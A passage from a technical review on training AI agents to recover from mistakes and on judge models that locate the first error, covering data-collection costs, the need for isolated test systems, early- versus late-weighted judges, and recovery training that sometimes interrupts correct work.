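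Collecting the data can also be expensive and unsafe. Hu and colleagues spent about $4,700 on the teacher model's recovery attempts alone. An agent meant to make real mistakes may delete files or send messages. It needs an isolated system with invented accounts and data, because restoring the machine to a saved state doesn't recall emails it has already sent. Judges have an advantage over policies here because they can learn from records of past incidents without any agent having to repeat them.

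Finally, judges that score better late in a run may be less accurate early on. Gao and colleagues trained two versions of their smallest judge, one giving more weight to early prefixes and the other to late ones. Many post-error prefixes are late, though not all late prefixes are post-error. The late-weighted version picked a right answer for 46.5% of MATH problems, compared with 43.1% for the early-weighted version, but its F1 for finding the first error was lower, at 37.2 compared with 40.1. A small Llama model showed the same trade-off.

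Recovery training can also make a policy interrupt work that is going well. The agent in *RIPPLE* stopped to reflect on 8.9% of prefixes that contained no deviation, compared with 71.5% for an agent that reflected at regular intervals. On SWE-bench Pro, the training turned 8.8% of the tasks from failures into successes and 2.3% from successes into failures. The phone agents in *AndroidFlux* mostly kept their ordinary performance when their training mixed normal states with error states. A judge's training data should probably contain both as well.
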